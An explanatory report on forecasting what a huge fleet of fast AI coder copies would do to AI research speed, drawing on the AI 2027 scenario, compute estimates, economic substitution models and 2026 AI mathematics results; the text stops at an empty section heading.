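# Can Anyone Predict What Huge Numbers of Fast AI Copies of a Top Human Coder Would Do?

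## What is the workforce in question, and why do forecasters disagree about it?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to the end of the decade. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing whichever AI developer leads the field. In the March 2027 entry, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at once of Agent-3, a new model that codes better than any human. The authors estimate that this workforce equals 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times.

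In this report, "the fleet" means a very large number of AI copies that each code as well as a top human and work many times faster. Nobody has yet run one on that scale. Some forecasters still model the fleet mathematically and derive dates for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Their critics argue that nobody can foresee what such a strange workforce would do, and that any forecast past the day it starts work is speculation.

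### One model, many workers

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusted. In the scenario, the file is several terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can load it onto many machines, and each machine can work on many tasks at once. A "copy" is one of these running threads of work. It has the same weights as the other copies, but its own task and its own record of what it has done so far. So a company that has one AI coder as good as its best engineer can run as many copies of it as its chips can support.

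*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario by one of its co-authors, estimates how many copies could run in 2027. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. To produce the next token for each task, a chip has to read from memory the model's weights and the working notes for every task it is serving. Dean assumes a model of 10 trillion weights, which takes up 5 terabytes, and a specialised chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. After some allowance for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for working notes, enough for 440 tasks, with one copy working on each. The weights and notes total 16 terabytes, and the chip reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at that speed.

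The company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. If it spreads the model over ten chips and gives it only ten tasks, each copy gets about 1,350 tokens a second, but a thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies. Dean's guess for early 2027 lies between these extremes, with 300,000 copies each running at 230 tokens a second, roughly 20 times the speed of human thought. Together they would use 6 percent of the leading company's computing power. Dean thinks going much above that would make little sense, because the company would then have plenty of research labour but too little computing power left for experiments. The scenario has 200,000 copies, but the difference hardly matters when the inputs are this rough. Dean describes the split of a company's chips between uses as a best guess.

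Fifty thousand top coders working at 30 times human speed do 50,000 × 30 = 1.5 million years of top-coder work per calendar year, or about 4,100 years of work per day. If that work is split evenly among 200,000 copies, each copy does as much as 7.5 top coders at normal human speed.

The figure is enormous, but it counts only labour. The 30-fold speed shortens any coding job, while the 50,000 copies help only if the job can be split into parts. A job that can't be split and would take the best coder 30 days still takes the fleet a day. The figure also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need. Nor does it include research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results, which is partly why OpenBrain keeps its human staff. Checking is left out too, and in the scenario humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one.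 Copies of one set of weights presumably share its blind spots, so a second copy's review is less useful than a second person's. Because of bottlenecks like these, the fleet in the scenario speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by a factor of only 4.

### From coder to superintelligence

To predict when the fleet would arrive, the forecasters needed a more precise definition. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" by what a company could do with 5 percent of its computing budget. It could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent that thinks only 20 times faster than a human could still meet it, say by taking fewer wrong turns. The AI must also match other top coders in their own specialities.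 By this standard, 50,000 such agents are enough for a company with up to about 1,700 researchers.

"Coding" here means implementing experiments, not coming up with them or deciding which to run first. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but they did not require this.

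Further milestones follow, and a weaker one now comes before it:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding work of the company's best coder 30 times faster, cheaply enough to run 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the best human AI researcher's whole job, including choosing what to study, with the same advantages in speed and numbers |
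| Superintelligent AI researcher | Stand twice as far above the best human AI researcher as that person stands above the company's median researcher |
| Superintelligence | Stand twice as far above the best human professional as that person stands above the median one, at virtually every cognitive task |

The automated coder is the newest concept. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, made it the headline milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version of its equations. An AI qualifies if it can use 5 percent of the company's computing power to keep the work going, without any human coders, as fast as it would go with human coders and no AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler criterion, which is that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

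An automated coder only has to match the existing staff, while a superhuman coder has to provide 30 times as many coders, each working 30 times as fast, so the first could arrive without supplying 1.5 million coder-years of work a year. The same revision loosened the definition of the superhuman AI researcher. Since December 2025, that researcher has only had to match the productivity of the best human researchers, without the two factors of 30. Forecasts of that milestone made in 2025 and in 2026 therefore refer to somewhat different things.

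### Where the straight lines stop

In a note at the end of its 2026 chapter, the scenario AI 2027 calls its forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded than what follows." This is partly because 2026 was nearer, and partly because the forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends straight trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement, and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Such trends are a fair guide as long as the things that drive them continue as before. In the scenario's 2027, AI begins to do a large part of AI research, so progress in AI starts to affect its own speed. AI 2027 adjusts its trends upward to allow for this, and calls such dynamics "inherently much less predictable."

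They also roughly estimated their uncertainty about the pace. In the scenario, AI takes one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. They thought it plausible that this would happen up to about five times faster or slower, or anywhere from ten weeks to five years. By October 2027 in the story, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They had called the whole project "an impossible task" at the outset, though one worth attempting.

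It is now the end of 2026, and the straight-line forecasts held up tolerably for most of the period. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from it that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate, a level of AI-driven acceleration that came five months earlier than in the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration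 compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this estimate. Outsiders cannot retrace it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. And less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave a probability below 4 percent to so large an acceleration by November. The acceleration does seem to have started, but sooner than the forecasters expected.

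### Five things one might try to predict

People who argue about whether the fleet's effects can be predicted often have different effects in mind. There are at least five things to predict, and some are harder to predict than others.

The size of the workforce depends mostly on chips, memory and money. Dean's figure could be several times too high or too low, but it is still an ordinary estimate because it starts from quantities that engineers already measure.

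The pace of research is harder to predict. Forecasters express it as a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with humans alone. At a speed-up of 4, one week brings as much progress as four weeks of unaided human work. Someone can have a view on this number without knowing what any of the research is about.

To predict when the later milestones will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate the pace of research, how much research remains, and how quickly it gets harder. The uncertainties in these estimates multiply. Assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put their median for superintelligence at April 2028, but their 80 percent interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

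The scenario also names some of the discoveries, though only as guesses. In March 2027 OpenBrain works out how to let a model reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, and how to train a model to quickly reach answers that an earlier model reached only after long effort. The scenario says that the first AIs to automate research might still think in mostly readable English, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic." So a forecast can be right about the pace of research and still get the outcome wrong because it is mistaken about what is discovered.

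The effects on society come last. In the scenario, China steals a model, an insider leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of officials and executives decides whether to slow down. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the team tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as whether governments would get involved, and then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. Lifland recalled a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent for the particular goals that the AIs end up with. Lifland also pointed out a problem with always choosing the most likely event. If each month has a 3 percent chance of something wild, a writer who does this will never include a wild event, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 percent, assuming the months are independent.

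Someone can consistently think that the workforce's size is predictable but its effects on society are not, or place the limit of what can be predicted anywhere between the two. So an argument about one forecasting target may not apply to another. An estimate of how fast the fleet would work might be sound even if nobody can say what it would discover. A good record of predicting chip counts is also little reason to believe a forecast of what governments will do.

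### The two positions

The forecasters think people can reason about the fleet, strange as it would be. They say its size can be estimated from the supply of chips, and that people understand the research process it would join well enough to ask where bottlenecks would arise. They combine such judgements in a takeoff model, a set of equations and estimated inputs that gives a probability distribution for how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period from the automation of coding or AI research to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project states that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. On AXRP, Lifland said there was a lot of uncertainty about the feedback loops, but he still found it very plausible, given the numbers, that progress would be very fast. The forecasters consider even a wide range of dates useful, and they prefer to make their guesses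 public so that others can change them.

Critics hold that no past evidence shows what the fleet would do, because nothing like it has existed. The long trends behind the models come overwhelmingly from years in which humans did the research. A fleet doing four thousand years of expert work a day would be a different situation, so applying equations fitted to the old one is a guess, however exact the output looks. A forecaster who accepted this view would make no predictions past the day the fleet starts work. Some critics add that the difficulty is one of principle, because anyone who knew what better researchers would find would already have found it. Even Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that there are far too many possible futures for anybody to map a path through them, though he did so while praising a forecast that had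 turned out well.

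## How much faster would AI research go with such a workforce?

A company with 30 times as many coders, each working 30 times as fast, would have 900 times as much coding labour, but AI 2027 forecasts that its research would go only about 5 times as fast. Most of the difference arises because coding is only one step in AI research.

AI research is a loop. A researcher has an idea for making training more efficient, writes code to test it, runs the test, waits for the results, studies them and decides what to try next. Suppose each loop takes ten days, five of them spent coding. If coding becomes 100 times faster, those five days shrink to 72 minutes, but the other five remain, so research goes 1.98 times faster. With instant coding, it would go twice as fast.

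This is Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Once s is large, p matters much more than s. If coding took up 90 percent of the loop, the same hundredfold gain would make research 9.2 times faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing about productivity at Anthropic, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. That is roughly the median of the estimates that people told Kwa were reasonable, and the true share is quite uncertain.

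Amdahl's law assumes that the research loop keeps the same steps in the same proportions, but a company with almost unlimited coding labor would change how it does research. It could write more code so as to run fewer experiments, or to learn more from each. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar point in reply to people who cite the law against them. They imagine an AI that chooses far better experiments than people do but doesn't speed up coding at all. Even if coding takes half of researchers' time, such an AI could more than double the pace, because each trip round the loop would achieve more. The arithmetic is right, but their example relies on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, and the fleet is only guaranteed to be good at coding. The fleet's effect on the pace of research depends most on how far extra coding can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

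### From 100 to 5

In their estimate for the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster. They start with the factor of 30 in the definition and raise this to about 100 to allow for the larger number of copies and for every copy being as good as the best coder instead of the average one. They then list what a research team could do with that labour and guess how much each use would speed up research as a whole.

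The biggest gain comes from concentrating computing power. Suppose a company splits its chips among several teams and its best team gets 20 percent. Giving that team all the chips would make it only about 1.5 times faster today, because there would be little important work to run on them while the team wrote code. If coding were almost instant, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and five times the chips would make it nearly five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gain for the company's research at 1.5 to 3 times.

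Teams would also look for smaller experiments, and for work that hardly needs chips, such as writing the software that helps a model use tools and handle long tasks. The forecast includes a further factor of 1.2 to 2 for this. But experiments can shrink only so far, because some techniques work only at large scale, as a researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 or GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

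Reducing waste would bring a further speedup of 1.2 to 2 times. The copies could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the answer is clear. Today even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. But the researchers Forethought interviewed said that large experiments lose little time to bugs, because teams usually try them at small scale first.

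The smallest gain, a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, comes from richer experiments that test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by 0.8 to 1 because the copies share blind spots.

The middle values of these five ranges (geometric means, since the factors multiply) give a speed-up of 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 = 5.8. That matches the result of the forecasters' own simulation, which has a 90 percent interval of 3.4 to 10. If all five factors were at the bottom of their ranges, the speed-up would be 1.9, about what Amdahl's law gives when coding is half the loop. If all were at the top, it would be 18. The interval is narrower because high and low draws in the simulation partly cancel out. Real mistakes may cancel less, because a forecaster who overrates how well coding can save chips will probably overrate it for several factors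 at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their actual uncertainty is larger than the interval.

The forecasters rounded 5.8 down to 5 after weighing reasons for a higher and a lower number. The coders might help somewhat with choosing experiments, and they could quickly build better training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. But thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected, and the same method gave an implausibly high result when applied to a more capable AI.

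### Thirty copies of every colleague

The nearest thing to direct expert evidence is a set of interviews that Forethought, a research organisation, published in March 2025. A year earlier, the interviewers had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI progress would be if a company had 30 AI copies of everyone who worked there, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Each copy would have the skills of the person it replaced and could do anything that person did at a computer. The computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies.

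| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace, and how long it would take with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

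These researchers estimated that 900 times as much labour of every kind, not only coding, would make progress between 1.5 and 20 times faster. Forethought's summary gives the range as 2 to 20, which leaves out the first researcher's answer for the next three years. The researchers disagreed on whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that work was already waiting for chips. Another doubted that the labour would scale, since thousands of workers might mostly create work for each other, as engineers do when they review one another's code.

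Five people can't settle this, especially since the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks the interviewees' views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. All five emphasised how uncertain they were.

The interviews also provide a check on the forecasters' method of multiplying separate gains. Interviewers asked about both the overall speed-up and individual gains, such as experiments without bugs or better use of chips. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, multiplying each person's separate gains gives a typical speed-up of 14, while the direct answers average about 5. The gains overlap, since a team that has already stopped a bad experiment early can't save the same computing power again by shrinking that experiment. The estimate of 5.8 for the superhuman coder also came from multiplying separate gains, so it may be too high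 for the same reason. Reducing it in the same proportion would give a speed-up of about 2, although the interviews concerned a fully automated company and the proportion might be different for coders alone.

### 417, 26 or 24

Kokotajlo and Lifland used their 2025 definition, with both factors at 30, to make three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses what to study.

They first extended the list of gains, multiplying the coder's 5 by seven more factors. These included 2 to 8 for the better research taste that comes from having so many more researchers think about what to do next, and 1.5 to 5 for each researcher's own taste. The result was 417, with a 90 percent interval of 130 to 1,900. They rejected it because it "feels too high", and because their other two methods seemed more reliable and gave similar answers to each other.

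Their second method breaks the change into stages. In the first, everyone at the company becomes 30 times faster while the supply of chips stays the same, so each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. The forecasters used informal polls to estimate how much that would slow progress. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would cut progress to 60 percent of its normal pace. The same six thought that ten times the computing power would make them only 1.18 times faster, and the median in a Twitter poll of 185 people was between 1.2 and 2. Researchers at the leading companies depend more on chips than these respondents do, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60 percent to 40. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the computing power gave 22 percent, so research in this stage would go about 7 times faster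 (30 × 0.22).

The forecasters multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best. To get the second number, they asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there instead of the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has a mixture of abilities, so they reduced this to its square root, 2.5. They then multiplied by between 0.25 and 0.95 for the loss of diversity, and arrived at an overall multiplier of 26, with an interval of 8 to 139.

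The third method starts with the average estimate of about 5 from Forethought's interviews. The interviewees were estimating the speed-up in all AI progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the figure to get the speed-up in software alone. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 and got 24, with an interval of 5 to 112. They settled on 25.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because both methods use the 2.5 from the same eight friends. The third method also leaves out the loss of diversity, and including it at the second method's middle value would cut 24 to about 12. The second method would have started from about 14 instead of 7 if the forecasters had kept the 60 percent from the Slack poll. They had sensible reasons for lowering it, but doing so halved the answer. A speed-up of 25 is a reasonable guess,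 but 10 or 50 would have been about as easy to defend.

### The cost of identical colleagues

Both estimates include a penalty for the copies being alike. Suppose a human reviewer misses a certain kind of bug one time in ten. If three reviewers miss such bugs independently, all three will miss the same one only one time in a thousand. But if they always miss the same bugs, all three will miss one time in ten, and adding another thousand reviewers like them won't help.

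The penalty is at most 20 percent for coders but could reach 75 percent for researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the coders can still ask their human colleagues for a fresh look. If AIs also choose the research, they might never test a promising idea that falls in their shared blind spot. The forecasters call their figure for researchers a wild guess, and nobody seems to have a better estimate.

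The copies' similarity might also have advantages. One person Forethought interviewed thought that human companies lose a lot to poor communication and to staff pursuing their own goals, and that workers with the same weights might coordinate better. But the interviewee added that most progress probably comes from a few exceptional experiments that companies manage to run despite these problems.

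### Can labour replace chips?

Economists have a standard way of asking how far more of one input can make up for too little of another. Applied to AI research, it treats research effort F as a product of computing power for research, K, and labour, L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, says how much computing power matters relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the chips set a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. At exactly 1 the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1 − γ), known as the Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling but diminishing returns. Here is what 900 times as much labour does to research effort if the chips stay the same and the two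 inputs have equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in research effort from 900 times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |
| 2 | 240 times | no limit |

Few numbers in this debate matter as much as σ, and nobody has measured it well. The best-known attempt is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies raised computing power per employee by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in its relative price, that suggests computing power and researchers are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found a rise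 of 2.58 percent, so their estimate of σ is 2.58, well within the range for substitutes.

They then tried assuming that researchers need a certain number of experiments at close to the scale of the company's best model, rather than a certain amount of raw computing power. These experiments need more chips as the best model grows, so each has become more expensive even as chips have become cheaper. With this one change, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

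The estimate falls at one end of the table or the other depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result, and it did. There are also only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use for research, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, an assumption they admit could make their second estimate badly wrong.

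That assumption now looks doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. The two sources may separate research from training differently. Getting the ratio wrong would not have affected the elasticities if the ratio was constant. But estimates this far apart for the same company in the same year make it hard to be confident that it held steady for a decade.

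Without good direct evidence, people have borrowed figures from elsewhere. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which argued that guesses about AI should take into account how common complements are in other parts of the economy. Epoch's example was an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which, according to the table above, would limit the gain from even an infinite workforce to a factor of 5.

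A factory is not much like an AI laboratory, and there is also historical evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw computing power. Computing power for AI has grown much faster than research staff since the early 2010s. If the two were strong complements, companies should have run badly short of researchers long ago, and most of the extra chips would have been nearly useless, but progress continued. This evidence is weaker against Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which experiments needed more computing power as models grew, so the extra chips never piled up unused.

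Cunningham and colleagues call the existing findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better ones. Ideally, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much progress each made. That would be expensive, though less so with AI workers instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

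### Coding and the rest of the job

The same mathematics applies within a researcher's job, between the tasks that AI can do and those left to people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if AI can do a share α of research tasks and its labour is unlimited, research effort rises by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ now measures how well the tasks can replace one another. If α is one half, the limit is 2 when σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law. The limit is 5.9 at Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61, and 59 at 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range.

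The 5.9 does not support the forecasters' 5.8, because Tadepalli took the 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy and deliberately left experiment compute out of the calculation. The formula does show that Amdahl's limit of 2 is the most pessimistic case. If tasks can replace one another even moderately well, abundant coding labor would speed up research a good deal more.

Kwa has some evidence that extra coding can partly substitute for other research work, and estimates that the elasticity of substitution between them is at least 0.5. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding were half the job and strictly complementary to the rest, staff would have had no use for more than twice as much code. An elasticity above zero but below 0.5 would imply that AI makes coding more than 23 times faster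 per hour and that staff now spend less than 17 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds both implausible. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa raises both possibilities, and says that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Kwa also quotes a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that covers both kinds of bottleneck. The research speed-up equals the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. If coding is half of a researcher's job and becomes 100 times faster, and the elasticity between coding and everything else is 1, each researcher becomes √100 = 10 times as productive. With a fixed supply of chips, research then speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55,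 or about 3.5. A speed-up of 5 would require labour to be about 19 times as productive, and a speed-up of 25 would require about 350 times. These exponents are also guesses, but the method is different from multiplying five separate gains, and its result is not far from 5.

### Unlimited coding, fixed taste

The AI Futures Project says its newer model predicts fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. The newer model has separate terms for coding and research taste, so it can be used to estimate the effect of coding alone. On AXRP in August 2026, Lifland said that infinite coding labour, with research taste held at today's level, gives "15x uplift or something". The fleet is large but finite, so its uplift would presumably be smaller.

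Lifland's explanation is that a company that can code anything instantly still has a limited number of chips and chooses its experiments no better than before. Better research taste makes every experiment more useful. In the newer model, a company with five times better research taste gets five times as much out of the same computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes this as a second phase, in which superhuman taste speeds up research beyond what automated coding has already achieved.

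The gain from the second phase depends on how far AIs can surpass people in taste, the skill of choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends, who thought that taste alone would let a company of the best researchers make 3.25 times as much progress as a company of median ones. The forecasters see no sign that the best humans are near a limit. But one researcher whom Forethought interviewed said that many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. If that is right, superhuman taste would add little, and the company would need more chips to go much faster.

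## What have large numbers of AI agents done so far?

The estimates of 5 and 25 come mostly from people imagining a workforce they had never seen. During 2026, companies began to run enough AI agents to allow some comparison. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, running code and using other tools. None of these workforces matches the fleet, but for each one we can ask which results somebody could have predicted.

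### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. For roughly 90 years nobody had known whether the equations allowed a smooth flow to reach unlimited speed, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

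OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. A new model, still in training, had just begun to get remarkable scores, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages to others in their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff told some groups to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

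One of the easier problems on the list concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas, and passed these to other groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. One group had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to translate and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

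On this one problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote an average of 41 tokens a second and sent a message about every 20 minutes. The workforce in Dean's guess for early 2027 would produce about 170 times as much text per second. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. This fits Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), in which OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars."

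The Navier–Stokes problem had been on a famous list for 26 years, so anyone could have named it as a target. But OpenAI didn't know which of its targets would be solved, or which answer was right, and it began to favour Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result.

A few specialists might have guessed the route. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already realised that the outside force, which most experts left out of the problem, might break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been developing that approach for about a year, and the rumour that prompted OpenAI to start was about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the two men's use of its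 products helped to improve its models. So it's hard to say how much of the route the agents found unaided.

### Four thousand problems, mostly one agent each

OpenAI's mathematical results multiplied quickly. In May 2026, one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens to find. On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems.

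Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost every October result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, rather than a large team. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The release therefore shows what happens when many similar agents each work on a different problem and hardly need to coordinate.

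The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it at least partly solved about 9 percent. OpenAI considers 63 percent of those 372 fully solved, which is about 6 percent of all the problems attempted. Another 27 percent are special cases. At the release, 42 percent had a complete proof that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Leech and colleagues, 14 more needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

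Somebody could perhaps have roughly predicted the 9 percent, but the earlier rates are a poor guide. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results in August, a rate of 2 percent. If the rumour is true, the rate more than quadrupled by October. But Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45 percent from another OpenAI announcement before October. The problem sets were different each time, and the rates depend on the choice of problems as well as the strength of the model, so a forecaster would need to know both.

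Predicting which problems would be solved was harder still. If OpenAI had known which 372 it would solve, it could have avoided using computing power on the other 3,600. The solved problems also covered a wide range of subjects. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone and 37 in combinatorics, on subjects from faster ways to multiply matrices to how many colours it takes to colour a plane.

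Experts had predicted some of the answers correctly but not others. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes three of them. One proof showed that programs with very little memory gain no power from making random choices, which hardly any expert had doubted. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Many experts had suspected that the conjecture was false. The third answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

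Some results came in an unexpected order. A 199-page paper narrowed the region that can contain certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined anybody would prove such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it presumably took far more than three hours.

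The proofs were the least predictable part. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found a strange recursive construction in the new proof and called it "alien craziness." The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood hardly any of the proofs yet. So a good forecaster might have predicted roughly how many problems would be solved, and whether some conjectures were true, without any idea of how the proofs would go.

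### Twice the code

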